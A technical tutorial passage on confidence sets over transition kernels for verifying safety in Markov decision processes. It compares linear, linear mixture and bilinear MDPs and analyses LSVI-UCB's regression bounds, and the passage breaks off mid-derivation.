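# Linear MDPs and linear mixture MDPs as sources of confidence sets over transition models

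## Transition models, confidence sets and what a verifier needs

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves from state to state, partly by chance and partly in response to a controller's actions. It is the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from experience, and in probabilistic verification, where a program checks whether a random system meets a specification. Textbook methods in both fields start from exact transition probabilities. In practice, those probabilities must be estimated from a finite record of past transitions, and many models are compatible with the same record. Any claim about the system's safety then depends on which models the data rule out, and on whether the data constrain the whole model or only some of its consequences.

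Formally, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s,a) and a transition kernel P, where P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s' after action a in state s. In the finite-horizon case the process stops after H steps, and H is the horizon. A policy π picks an action π_k(s) in state s at step k. The value function V_k(s) is the expected total reward under the policy from step k to the end, starting in s. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, write [PV](s,a) for the expectation of V at the next state, that is, the sum of P(s'|s,a)V(s') over all s'. With that shorthand the values obey the Bellman equation

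V_k(s) = r(s,a) + [PV_{k+1}](s,a), where a = π_k(s),

which one solves backwards from the last step. The kernel enters the equation only through the expectation of a single function of the next state, V_{k+1}.

### The probability of reaching an unsafe state

Let U be a set of unsafe states. The probability that the process enters U within H steps is the expected reward in a modified MDP, where the process never leaves U after entering it and the only reward is 1 at the end if the process is in U. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, write this probability as a recursion. At the horizon, V_H(s) is 1 for s in U and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps, V_k(s) is 1 in U and [PV_{k+1}](s,π_k(s)) outside it. Then V_0(s) is the probability of reaching U from s, and 1 − V_0(s) is the probability of staying safe. Taking the action with the smallest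 expected V_{k+1} at each step gives the safest policy, and under mild continuity conditions no policy with memory or randomisation does better.

The rest of this section uses the example of a drone hovering in gusty wind, with one action and a horizon of two steps. From state A, a northward gust carries the drone to state B with probability p. From B, a southward gust drives it into a wall with probability 1 − p. Without these gusts, it lands safely. The recursion gives V_1(B) = 1 − p and V_1(A) = 0, so V_0(A) = p(1 − p). With p = 0.7, the drone hits the wall with probability 0.21.

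Errors in the kernel pass through the recursion in a simple way. Suppose that P̂ is an estimate of P, that V̂ is the value function computed from P̂, and that the two kernels never disagree by more than ε about the expectation of any V̂_{k+1}. Outside U,

V̂_k − V_k = [(P̂ − P)V̂_{k+1}] + [P(V̂_{k+1} − V_{k+1})].

The first term is at most ε in size. The second is an average of the error one step later, so the total error in the reach probability is at most Hε. No such bound exists without a finite horizon. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin tossed forever. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if the coin can land heads and 0 if it cannot, and no finite run of tails can show which case holds.

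### Confidence sets and their failure probability

A confidence set with failure probability δ is a set, computed from the data, that contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the random draw of the data, since the true kernel is fixed and a new record of transitions would yield a different set.

For a coin, the confidence set is an interval of possible values for the probability of heads. After 1,000 tosses with 400 heads, Kueffner and colleagues conclude that this probability likely lies between 0.3 and 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, an interval with a margin of 0.1 misses the true value with probability at most 2e⁻²⁰, about four in a billion. Allowing a failure probability of δ = 0.05 reduces the margin to 0.043.

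These figures hold when the experimenter chooses the number of tosses beforehand. A common alternative is to keep gathering data until the computed interval is narrow enough. The stopping time then depends on the data, so the fixed-time guarantee no longer applies to the final interval. Kueffner and colleagues show that for intervals whose width shrinks like 1/√t there are, with probability one, data-dependent stopping times at which the interval excludes the true value. They find this misuse of fixed-time guarantees in the correctness proofs of most earlier work on statistical verification of MDPs. The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of sets that, with probability 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however long the series runs.

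### Bounds on test functions and sets of whole kernels

There are two kinds of guarantee that one can extract from data about a kernel. A value-level guarantee bounds the error in the expected next-step value of particular functions: for each function f in some class,

|[P̂f](s,a) − [Pf](s,a)| ≤ ε_f(s,a).

The functions f are the test functions. A model-level confidence set is a set of complete kernels that contains the true kernel with probability at least 1 − δ. A complete kernel assigns a probability to every next state for every state and action.

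A model-level set always yields value-level bounds. In *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Pike-Burke (2020) consider the set of all kernels whose distribution at each state and action lies within a stated divergence of the observed frequencies. For any function V, the largest amount by which a distribution in the set can raise the expectation of V above its estimate bounds the error in that direction. The same calculation with −V bounds the error in the other direction. They use this to show that, when the states fit in a table, every algorithm that plans with the most favourable kernel in such a set has an equivalent that adds a bonus to estimated values instead of handling the set explicitly.

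The converse fails because many different distributions can satisfy a bound on one expectation. Suppose a step can end in a safe landing, in an intermediate position from which a crash follows half the time, or in a crash. Let the test function be the eventual probability of a crash, which is 0, ½ and 1 for these outcomes. One kernel lands safely half the time and crashes half the time, while another always moves to the intermediate position. The test function has expected value ½ under both kernels, so its expectation cannot be used to distinguish them, yet the probability of a crash at this step is ½ under the first and 0 under the second.

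How much a value-level guarantee tells us about the kernel therefore depends on the class of test functions. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) defines the general notion, the integral probability metric: the largest difference in expectation between two distributions over all functions in a given class. Adding functions to the class can only increase the distance. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the result is the total variation distance, which is also the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. The two definitions agree, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves, because the function that separates two distributions best is the indicator of the event on which one of them has the larger probability. In the example above that event is "the intermediate position",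 with probability 0 under one kernel and 1 under the other. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, although they agree exactly on the expected value. (Some authors let the test functions range from −1 to 1, which doubles the number.)

A bound of ε on total variation at every state and action is therefore a value-level guarantee for all bounded functions at once. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) bounds the error for a function f by ε times its span, the gap between its largest and smallest value. Reach probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the error is at most ε per step and Hε in total, for every unsafe set and every policy. If the guarantee covers only a narrower class of functions, one has to check that the functions in the recursion belong to it. V̂_{k+1} depends on the same data as P̂, so a bound for a single function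 fixed in advance does not cover it.

### Ridge regression and the confidence ellipsoid

In a large state space no one can count transitions separately for each state and action. Linear models replace the counts with a regression. Each observation i consists of a vector φ_i with d entries and a number y_i, and the model is y_i = φ_i·θ* plus noise, for an unknown vector θ*. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ > 0 on the size of the answer, gives the estimate

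θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i y_i, where Λ = λI + Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ.

The matrix Λ, the regularised Gram matrix, records how much data there is in each direction. It also defines a norm, ‖v‖_Λ = √(vᵀΛv), in which to measure the error. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Λ ≤ β.

The set of all θ within this distance of θ̂ is the confidence ellipsoid. Its radius β depends on the noise level, δ, λ and a bound on the length of θ* that is fixed in advance, and it grows no faster than roughly √(d log t) with the number t of observations. The theorem requires noise that has mean zero given the past and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian. Bounded noise always meets the tail condition. Each input φ_i may depend on everything that happened before it, as it does when a learning policy chooses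 actions based on past data. The theorem holds for all t simultaneously, so it still applies when the stopping time depends on the data.

The ellipsoid has an equivalent form as a bound on predictions. For every vector φ,

|φ·θ̂ − φ·θ*| ≤ β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}, where ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Jin and colleagues interpret 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction φ, so the error bound is β divided by the square root of that number. For example, if there are two coordinates, λ = 1, and the data contain a hundred observations along the first axis and one along the second, then Λ has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. The bound is about 0.10β along the first axis and 0.71β along the second.

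A confidence ellipsoid is a set of parameter vectors, and whether it also defines a set of transition kernels depends on what the vectors represent. In a linear mixture MDP, the unknowns are the weights on known kernels, so each vector determines a complete kernel. In a linear MDP, the unknowns are measures over next states, and a regression on one function of the next state estimates only that function's expectation.

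### Rectangular sets

Sets of kernels also differ in whether the choices at different states and actions depend on each other. A set is rectangular if the kernel at each state and action can be chosen independently of the choice everywhere else. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call this (s,a)-rectangularity to distinguish it from the weaker s-rectangularity, which allows dependence between actions in the same state but not between states. The usual rectangular set is an interval MDP, which has a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability.

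In the drone example, suppose the data put p, the probability of a northward gust, between 0.6 and 0.8. The resulting set of kernels is not rectangular, because the same p determines the transitions in both states. The probability of hitting the wall from A is p(1 − p), which ranges from 0.16 to 0.24. If we drop the requirement that p be the same in both states and keep only the intervals, A leads to B with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and B leads to the wall with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. This larger set is rectangular, but it includes kernels that no single value of p could produce. The worst combines 0.8 in A with 0.4 in B and hits the wall with probability 0.32, while the best gives 0.12. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a set with separate parameters for two states is s-rectangular, but requiring the parameters to be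 equal makes it lose this property while remaining convex.

The larger, rectangular set makes computation easier because the worst case splits into a separate problem at each state and action. The recursion for the reach probability changes only in that each step takes the largest expectation of V_{k+1} that the set allows. For intervals, one can find this maximum by sorting the next states from most to least dangerous, giving each its lower bound, and then assigning the remaining probability in that order, up to each state's upper bound, until none remains. The recursion may use a different kernel on a second visit to the same state, which can only make the answer more cautious. For general convex sets, computing the worst case can be NP-hard even for a single fixed policy.

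### What a verifier takes in and returns

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether a property holds for every model in a set. Its inputs are the set, a policy, an initial state, an unsafe set U, a horizon H and a threshold. It computes bounds on the reach probability over the set and compares them with the threshold. If the upper bound is at or below the threshold, the property holds for all models. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the property fails for all of them. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For the drone and a threshold of 0.25, a verifier that uses the single wind parameter returns "safe", since the worst case is 0.24. A verifier that uses the separate intervals finds a range from 0.12 to 0.32, so its result is inconclusive. The results differ because the verifiers were given different sets, and each result is correct for its set.

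Established tools do this for interval models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, the model checker Storm. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) takes the guaranteed probability of meeting a specification to be the minimum over every way of resolving the intervals, including ways that depend on the whole history of the run.

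A verifier must check every kernel in the confidence set because any of them could be the true one. If it skipped even one, the answer "safe" would carry no guarantee. When it checks them all, "safe" can be wrong only if the set has missed the true kernel, which happens with probability at most δ. Grand-Clément sets the corresponding fact for rewards as an exercise, which is to show that a policy that is optimal against the worst case achieves its worst-case return in the true system with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. The argument also permits a verifier to use a larger set than the data require, as with the drone's separate intervals. This leaves more cases undecided but does not make a wrong "safe" more likely.

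Some safety proofs don't need a set of kernels. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, point out that an upper bound on the unsafe probability can show that a system is safe enough, without computing the probability itself. A barrier function is one way to get such a bound. It is a function B of the state that is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 on U. If B is at most η at the start, and its expectation rises by at most c ≥ 0 in any step from a safe state, then the probability of reaching U within H steps is at most η + cH. The proof uses the kernel only through the expectation of B, and the analyst can choose B before seeing any data, so a value-level guarantee with error ε for this one function is enough. The bound becomes η + (c + ε)H, with c now computed from the estimated kernel.

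The result depends heavily on the choice of B. For a one-dimensional random walk over ten steps, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtain a lower bound of 0.8275 on the safety probability when B is a polynomial of degree four, but only the trivial bound of 0 when B is the indicator of the unsafe set. A new unsafe set generally requires a new B, whose expectation the earlier guarantee may not bound. A model-level set has no such restriction, since each of its kernels can be used to compute the probability of reaching any set of states within H steps.

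## What is known and what is unknown in the two linear forms

Both linear forms write P(s'|s,a) as a sum of d products, each with one known factor and one unknown factor. In a linear MDP, the known factors depend on the current state and action, and the unknown factors depend on the next state. In a linear mixture MDP, the known factors depend on the state, action and next state together, and the unknown factors are constants. This difference determines how many numbers an analyst has to estimate from data and how much they have to know beforehand.

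### Linear MDPs: known features, unknown measures

In a linear MDP, the analyst knows a feature map φ, which gives a vector of d numbers for every state and action. What the analyst does not know is a list of d measures μ_1, …, μ_d over next states, with

P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s') = Σ φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s').

A measure assigns a weight to every set of next states. Unlike a probability distribution, it can have any total weight, and Jin and colleagues also allow negative weights, provided that P is a valid transition kernel. Their definition also makes the reward linear in φ, but the transition model does not depend on that.

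The model is easiest to picture when the entries of φ(s,a) are nonnegative and sum to one, and each μ_i is a probability distribution. One can then generate the next state by picking an index i with probability φ_i(s,a) and drawing from μ_i. Suppose the states are web pages and φ gives the mix of topics on each page. A reader on a page that is 70% sport and 30% politics opens a page drawn from the sport distribution with probability 0.7 and from the politics distribution with probability 0.3. The analyst knows the topic mix of every page but does not know which pages each distribution favours.

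Probabilities must sum to one at every state and action, so φ(s,a)·μ(𝒮) = 1, where μ(𝒮) is the vector of the measures' totals over the state space. Jin and colleagues point out that all the feature vectors must therefore lie in a single hyperplane, which limits the choice of features. For example, one state-action pair can't have twice the feature vector of another, because its probabilities would then sum to two.

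The definition also needs a scale, because multiplying φ by ten and dividing μ by ten leaves P unchanged. Jin and colleagues require ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1 and ‖μ(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d. The confidence ellipsoid needs a bound on the length of its unknown vector, which in a linear MDP is Σ μ(s')V(s'), where V is the regression's target function. The bound on μ(𝒮) does not fully control this length when the measures can be negative, because large positive and negative parts may cancel in the total. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the length of Σ μ(s')g(s') to be at most a constant times √d for every function g with values between −1 and 1.

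In a linear MDP, d is the number of unknown measures. With n states, these measures amount to dn unknown numbers, since each next state s' has its own unknown vector μ(s'). If there are infinitely many states, the model can have infinitely many degrees of freedom even when d is 1.

### Linear mixture MDPs: known base models, unknown weights

The drone in gusty wind is a linear mixture MDP. Each wind direction defines a complete kernel, P_1 for north and P_2 for south, and the true kernel is pP_1 + (1 − p)P_2. The analyst knows both kernels, so p is the only unknown.

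In general,

P(s'|s,a) = Σ θ_i P_i(s'|s,a),

with d known base models P_i and an unknown weight vector θ. The same weights apply in every state. In the strict version, which appears in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (2022), the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so every admissible θ gives a valid kernel. Much of the theory uses a looser version in which θ can be any real vector within a stated length and the P_i are any known functions of (s,a,s'). Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, say explicitly that these functions need not be nonnegative or sum to one.

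Papers use different names for the same form. Zhou, He and Gu (2020), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping*, call the linear mixture MDP a "linear kernel MDP". Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, call it a "linear MDP", which is the usual name for the other form. Readers therefore have to check a paper's definition to know which form a theorem covers.

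Normalisation is simpler than in the linear MDP because θ is the unknown vector in the regression. Zhou and colleagues require that ‖θ‖ ≤ √d and that, for every V with values between 0 and 1, the vector with entries Σ_{s'} P_i(s'|s,a)V(s') has length at most √d. Zhang and Sinclair assume a known bound B on ‖θ‖ and require that, for each i, the absolute values |P_i(s'|s,a)| sum to at most 1 over next states s'. A strict mixture of genuine kernels meets all these conditions, with B = 1.

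If one base model is accurate in calm air and another in turbulence, no single pair of constant weights is accurate in both. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, let the weights vary with the state and action. With K base models, model k gets weight [Wφ(s,a)]_k, where φ(s,a) is a known d-dimensional feature vector and W is an unknown K × d matrix. If the features indicate which of d regions of the state-action space contains (s,a), each region has its own set of weights. As Zhou and colleagues note, this is still a linear mixture in the looser sense, with the products φ_j(s,a)P_k(s'|s,a) as known functions and the Kd entries of W as unknowns (15 for three base models and five regions).

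In both forms, the unknowns can also change from one step to the next. For each step, Jin and colleagues allow separate measures, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) allows a separate θ. This multiplies the number of unknowns by the horizon H.

### Tabular MDPs in each form

An MDP is tabular if its states and actions are few enough to list, with no assumed relation between the entries of the table. Any tabular MDP with S states and A actions fits both forms, but the dimensions differ.

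A finite MDP with S states and A actions can be written in either form. In the linear MDP, each state-action pair has its own coordinate. The feature vector φ(s,a) is 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and the coordinate's measure is the whole distribution P(·|s,a), so d = SA. In the linear mixture MDP, each triple (s,a,s') has its own coordinate. The known function for a triple is 1 at that triple and 0 elsewhere, and its weight is the single probability P(s'|s,a), so d = S²A.

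With 10 states and 2 actions, d is 20 for the linear MDP and 200 for the linear mixture MDP. Both have 200 unknown numbers, but each coordinate of the linear MDP holds a distribution with 10 entries, while each coordinate of the mixture holds one number. Comparing the d in a theorem about linear MDPs with the d in a theorem about mixtures is therefore misleading unless one accounts for what each d counts.

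The indicator functions in the mixture are not kernels, since each is zero at all but one state-action pair. With kernels as base models and real weights, the minimum number of base models is slightly lower, at SA(S − 1) + 1, or 181 in the example, because the probabilities at every pair have the same sum.

### Why neither class contains the other

Zhou et al. and Cai et al. both state that neither form includes the other. This claim must be about families of kernels rather than individual MDPs, because any single MDP is a linear mixture with d = 1 if its true kernel is the only base model. An analyst fixes the features or base models before seeing the data, and that choice has to cover every kernel that might be true.

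If the only feature in a linear MDP is the constant φ(s,a) = 1, then d = 1 and P(s'|s,a) = μ(s'), so the next state is drawn from the same unknown distribution over n states whatever the current state and action. A linear mixture MDP that covers every possible μ must include the n kernels that always jump to one particular state. These kernels are linearly independent, so the mixture needs at least n base models. It needs no more than n, because base model j can always jump to state j, with θ_j as the probability of that state. If the state space is continuous, no finite mixture covers every μ.

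For the other direction, arrange n states in a ring, with one action. At each step the process stays where it is with probability θ and otherwise moves to the next state round the ring. This is a mixture of two base models, "stay" and "move on", so d = 2. Now write the transition probabilities as an n × n matrix. In a linear MDP this matrix is the product of an n × d matrix of features and a d × n matrix of measures, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. The determinant of the ring's matrix is θⁿ − (θ − 1)ⁿ. It is nonzero whenever θ ≠ ½, and the rank is then n. A linear MDP therefore needs d ≥ n, which is no better than a table with one row per state. (For θ = ½ and even n the determinant vanishes and the rank drops to n − 1, which hardly helps.)

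A base model in a linear mixture MDP can depend on the current state, so a single base model can represent "move one step around the ring" from every state. The measures in a linear MDP describe destinations that don't depend on the current state. Two states can share a measure only if they lead to the same places, and one step around the ring leads to a different place from each state.

Zhou and colleagues give a continuous example of the same effect. The state is a real number, and each step adds a whole-number shift i, with unknown probability θ_i, plus Gaussian noise whose spread depends on the action. The transition model is a mixture with one base model per shift, but it cannot be factorised using finitely many features of the current state and action.

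The rank of the transition matrix is only a lower bound on the dimension of a linear MDP, because the features must be known before the data arrive. The drone example has four states: A, B, landed and crashed. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the 4 × 4 matrix has rank 3, because the row for B is p times the row for "landed" plus 1 − p times the row for "crashed". A linear MDP with d = 3 would need p and 1 − p as features of B, but p is unknown, so features that work for every p require d = 4.

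### Bilinear MDPs

A linear MDP has too many unknowns to count as a mixture because nothing limits the shape of its measures. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, add such a limit. Besides φ, they assume a known feature map ψ on next states, with d' entries, and an unknown d × d' matrix M such that

P(s'|s,a) = φ(s,a)·Mψ(s').

The measures are then μ(s') = Mψ(s'), so each one is a linear combination of d' known functions. Suppose ψ consists of 20 known bump-shaped densities, each centred on a different landing zone, and φ consists of 10 features of the current state and action. The unknown matrix M is 10 × 20, so there are 200 unknown numbers regardless of how many states there are. With a million states, an unrestricted linear MDP with the same φ would have ten million unknown numbers.

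A bilinear MDP is a linear MDP by construction. It is also a linear mixture in the looser sense, as Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, show by expanding the product:

P(s'|s,a) = Σ M_ij φ_i(s,a) ψ_j(s').

Each product φ_i(s,a)ψ_j(s') acts as a base model with weight M_ij, so the mixture has dimension dd'. Yang and Wang's normalisation bounds the size of φ and M and requires the matrix Σ ψ(s')ψ(s')ᵀ to be invertible. Invertibility makes the entries of ψ linearly independent as functions of the next state, so no two matrices M produce the same measures.

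Conversely, suppose that every kernel in a family fits both forms, with the feature map φ and base models P_i fixed in advance. The family lies within the span of the base models, so finitely many of its kernels span it. Each of these kernels has its own d measures. If ψ has all of these measures as its entries, every kernel in the family can be written as φ(s,a)·Mψ(s') for some matrix M. Bilinear MDPs are therefore exactly the overlap of the two classes, apart from any further constraints on M.

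Giving ψ one coordinate per state puts any linear MDP with a finite state space in the overlap, and Yang and Wang mention this choice as meeting their conditions. M is then the table of unknown measures, with dn entries. In the constant-feature example, M is a row of n numbers. In the ring example, it is an n × n matrix, which replaces the single unknown number θ. A bilinear model has fewer unknowns than this table only if the analyst knows enough about where transitions lead to use a ψ with fewer than n coordinates.

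This also explains a remark by Modi and colleagues that seems to contradict the previous section. They describe linear MDPs as the special case of their own model in which the base models ignore the current state and action. This is correct if the K base distributions are known, and the result is then a bilinear MDP in which ψ lists the distributions and M is the transpose of W. But some algorithms for linear MDPs work without knowing these distributions. No comparable algorithm is possible in the setting of Modi and colleagues, because a single unknown base model could be any MDP, and learning it takes a number of samples proportional to SA.

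### Where the known parts come from

The three forms ask for different knowledge in advance:

| Form | Known | Unknown | Unknown numbers with n states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | φ(s,a) | d measures | dn |
| Bilinear MDP | φ(s,a) and ψ(s') | a d × d' matrix | dd' |
| Linear mixture MDP | d base models P_i(s'\|s,a) | d weights | d |

For a linear MDP, the analyst must know the feature vector of each state-action pair, which determines how its next-state distribution relates to those of other pairs, but need not know the distributions themselves. A linear mixture MDP requires d complete candidate models, each giving a probability for every next state from every state and action. Formulas for these models are not always enough, because using them requires summing or integrating over all next states. Lin and colleagues note that earlier algorithms for bilinear and linear mixture MDPs assume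 an oracle that computes these integrals, and they call this assumption impractical.

Base models arise most naturally when we know how a system responds to a disturbance but not how often the disturbance occurs. Examples are the drone, where the disturbance is wind, and inventory planning, which is Zhang and Sinclair's motivating application. A shop with s items in stock orders another a items, and customers then ask for k items with unknown probability θ_k. Under base model k, the stock becomes s + a − k, or zero if demand exceeds supply. Every base model is deterministic, and θ is the unknown distribution of demand.

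Queues fit the linear mixture form only approximately. Ayoub and colleagues observe that in networks of queues with unknown arrival and processing rates, the transition probabilities over a short time step are nearly linear in those rates. For example, if a single queue has arrivals at 2 per hour and service at 3 per hour, then in one minute it grows by one with probability of about 2/60, shrinks by one with probability of about 3/60, and otherwise stays the same. The base models are "up", "down" and "stay". The error comes from minutes with more than one event, which have a probability of about 0.3% while the queue is busy. With a ten-minute time step, that probability is about 20%, and these three base models no longer describe the queue well.

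Modi and colleagues consider a learner that combines existing simulators of the same system, using data from the real system to determine the weights. Each simulator may be accurate in some regions and poor in others, because the teams that build them make different design choices and train on different data. Modi and colleagues do not assume that the combination is perfect, so their guarantee includes a penalty for the distance between the true kernel and the best available mixture.

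Physical constants are harder to fit into this form. Ayoub and colleagues mention friction and a robot's geometry as typical unknowns, but for their wider class of parametric models, which need not be linear in the unknowns. A block's sliding distance is inversely proportional to the coefficient of friction. If the block slides 10 metres at a coefficient of 0.1, it slides 5 metres at 0.2 and about 3.3 metres at 0.3. Under a mixture of the models for 0.1 and 0.3, the block stops at 10 metres or about 3.3 metres, never at 5. The mixture weights describe friction that changes at random from one step to the next, rather than a fixed, unknown coefficient.

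## Linear MDPs: estimating expected values without estimating the measures

A finite record of transitions cannot determine all the unknown measures of a linear MDP, but the Bellman equation uses only the expected next value [PV](s,a). For any fixed function V, this expectation depends on d unknown numbers, which algorithms for linear MDPs estimate instead of the measures.

### From measures to weight vectors

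In a linear MDP, the expected next value is

[PV](s,a) = Σ (φ(s,a)·μ(s'))V(s') = φ(s,a)·w_V, where w_V = Σ μ(s')V(s').

Both sums run over next states s'. The feature vector comes out of the sum because it does not depend on s'. In a continuous space, w_V is the integral ∫V dμ.

In the web-page example, let V be the probability that a reader who has reached a given page eventually subscribes. The two entries of w_V are the averages of V over pages drawn from the sport distribution and from the politics distribution. If these are 0.02 and 0.10, the probability that a reader on a page that is 70% sport and 30% politics eventually subscribes after the next click is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.044. With a million pages, the measures have two million unknown entries, but this calculation needs only the two entries of w_V.

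Ridge regression can estimate w_V from recorded transitions. Each transition has a feature vector φ_i and a target y_i = V(s'_i), the value of the observed next state. Given the state and action, the mean of y_i is φ_i·w_V, so the estimate is ŵ_V = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_i V(s'_i), where Λ is the Gram matrix. Changing V changes the targets but not the features or Λ.

The same substitution shows that action values are linear. The action value Q_k(s,a) of a policy is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at step k and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that the reward is also linear, r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·η. Then

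Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + [PV_{k+1}](s,a) = φ(s,a)·(η + Σ μ(s')V_{k+1}(s')).

This holds for every policy because the policy's later choices enter only through V_{k+1}, which the sum reduces to d numbers. The value function V_k(s) = Q_k(s,π_k(s)) need not be linear, since the policy can switch actions arbitrarily from one state to the next.

Jin and colleagues also prove a converse for finite state spaces in which every state has two actions with different feature vectors. If, for every policy, one step of the Bellman equation turns any linear action-value function into another linear one, then the transition probabilities must be linear in φ. The proof compares two policies that differ only in one state x. Subtracting their Bellman equations leaves P(x|s,a) times a constant, so P(x|s,a) is linear in φ(s,a).

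### LSVI-UCB line by line

Jin and colleagues build an algorithm on this regression and call it least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds, or LSVI-UCB. The learner plays a series of episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode is at most H. After t episodes, the record contains t transitions for each step k. Before the next episode, the algorithm sets Q_H = 0 and works backwards from the last step. At each step k it does the following:

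1. It forms the Gram matrix Λ_k from the t recorded transitions at that step.
2. For each recorded next state s'_i, it computes the target y_i = r_i + max_a Q_{k+1}(s'_i,a), which is the reward received plus the estimated value of the best action from s'_i.
3. It regresses the targets on the features, which gives w_k = Λ_k⁻¹ Σ φ_i y_i.
4. It defines Q_k(s,a) = min{φ(s,a)·w_k + β‖φ(s,a)‖, H}, with the norm taken in Λ_k⁻¹.

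The learner then plays the episode, always choosing the action with the largest Q_k, and adds the new transitions to the record.

The bonus β‖φ(s,a)‖ matches the confidence bound on the regression error, so with high probability Q_k is at least the optimal action value everywhere. The proof is by backward induction. If Q_{k+1} is nowhere below the optimal value, the expected regression targets at step k are not too low either, and the bonus covers the regression error. An action can therefore have a high Q_k because it is good or because the data provide little information about it, and trying it yields either reward or information. Capping Q_k at H does not push it below the optimal value, since no policy can collect more than H. The cap also keeps the regression targets bounded, as the confidence bound requires.

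LSVI-UCB represents Q_k by a formula with stored parameters and evaluates it only at recorded next states and at states the learner reaches, so it never loops over the state space. With A actions, K episodes and T = KH steps, the running time is of order d²AKT.

The bonus is easiest to interpret with one-hot features, where each state-action pair has its own coordinate. After 400 visits to a pair at some step, with λ = 1, the matching diagonal entry of Λ_k is 401, so the norm is 1/√401, or about 0.05, and the bonus is about 0.05β. Jin and colleagues need β of order dH. For the MDP with 10 states and 2 actions, d is 20, and with H = 10 this gives β = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bonus after 400 visits is then about 10, which equals the cap, so the upper bound is still trivial. Reducing the bonus to 1 takes about 40,000 visits. If β were of order H√d instead, about 2,000 visits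 would be enough.

### The bound for one function fixed in advance

For a function V chosen before the data arrive, the smaller radius is correct. Let ε_i = V(s'_i) − φ_i·w_V be the noise in observation i. Multiplying the regression formula by Λ gives

Λ(ŵ_V − w_V) = Σ φ_i ε_i − λw_V,

so the error at any state-action pair satisfies

|φ·ŵ_V − φ·w_V| ≤ (‖Σ φ_i ε_i‖ + √λ‖w_V‖) ‖φ‖,

where ‖w_V‖ is an ordinary length and the other two norms use Λ⁻¹. If V lies between 0 and H, the noise has mean zero and is at most H in size. The confidence theorem for ridge regression then bounds ‖Σ φ_i ε_i‖ by about H√(d log t + 2 log(1/δ)). The second term is at most H√(λd) under the usual normalisation. Both are of order H√d, up to logarithms.

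The proof requires V to be fixed. LSVI-UCB uses V_{k+1}(s') = max_a Q_{k+1}(s',a), which comes from regressions on later steps of the same episodes, and those steps start from the next states s'_i used in the regression at step k. V_{k+1} and the noise in that regression are therefore dependent, and the noise no longer has mean zero.

The estimate can be badly wrong when V is chosen after seeing the data. As an extreme case, suppose one state-action pair leads to a uniformly random page out of a million, and the data contain 400 visits to that pair. Let V be 1 on the pages that came up and 0 on all others. With one-hot features and λ = 1, the estimated expectation is 400/401, while the true one is at most 0.0004. The error arises because V was fitted to the noise, not because of a flaw in the regression.

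### Covering the functions that the algorithm can produce

LSVI-UCB cannot produce such a V when the number of features is small. Every value function that it computes has the form

V(s) = min{max_a [φ(s,a)·w + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a))], H},

with limits on the length of w, on β and on the smallest eigenvalue of Λ. Call this class 𝒱. Jin and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all of 𝒱 at once, so it no longer matters which member the data select.

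The class 𝒱 is infinite, but a finite list can approximate it. An ε-cover is a list of functions such that every V in 𝒱 is within ε of some function on the list, at every state. The listed functions do not depend on the data, so the fixed-function bound applies to each of them. If the list has N functions and each bound fails with probability at most δ/N, all N bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. This changes log(1/δ) to log(N/δ) in the squared radius.

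How large is N? A function in 𝒱 has two parameters, the vector w with d entries and the matrix β²Λ⁻¹ with d² entries. Rounding each entry to a fine grid gives a cover with

log N ≤ d log(1 + 4L/ε) + d² log(1 + 8√d B²/(λε²)),

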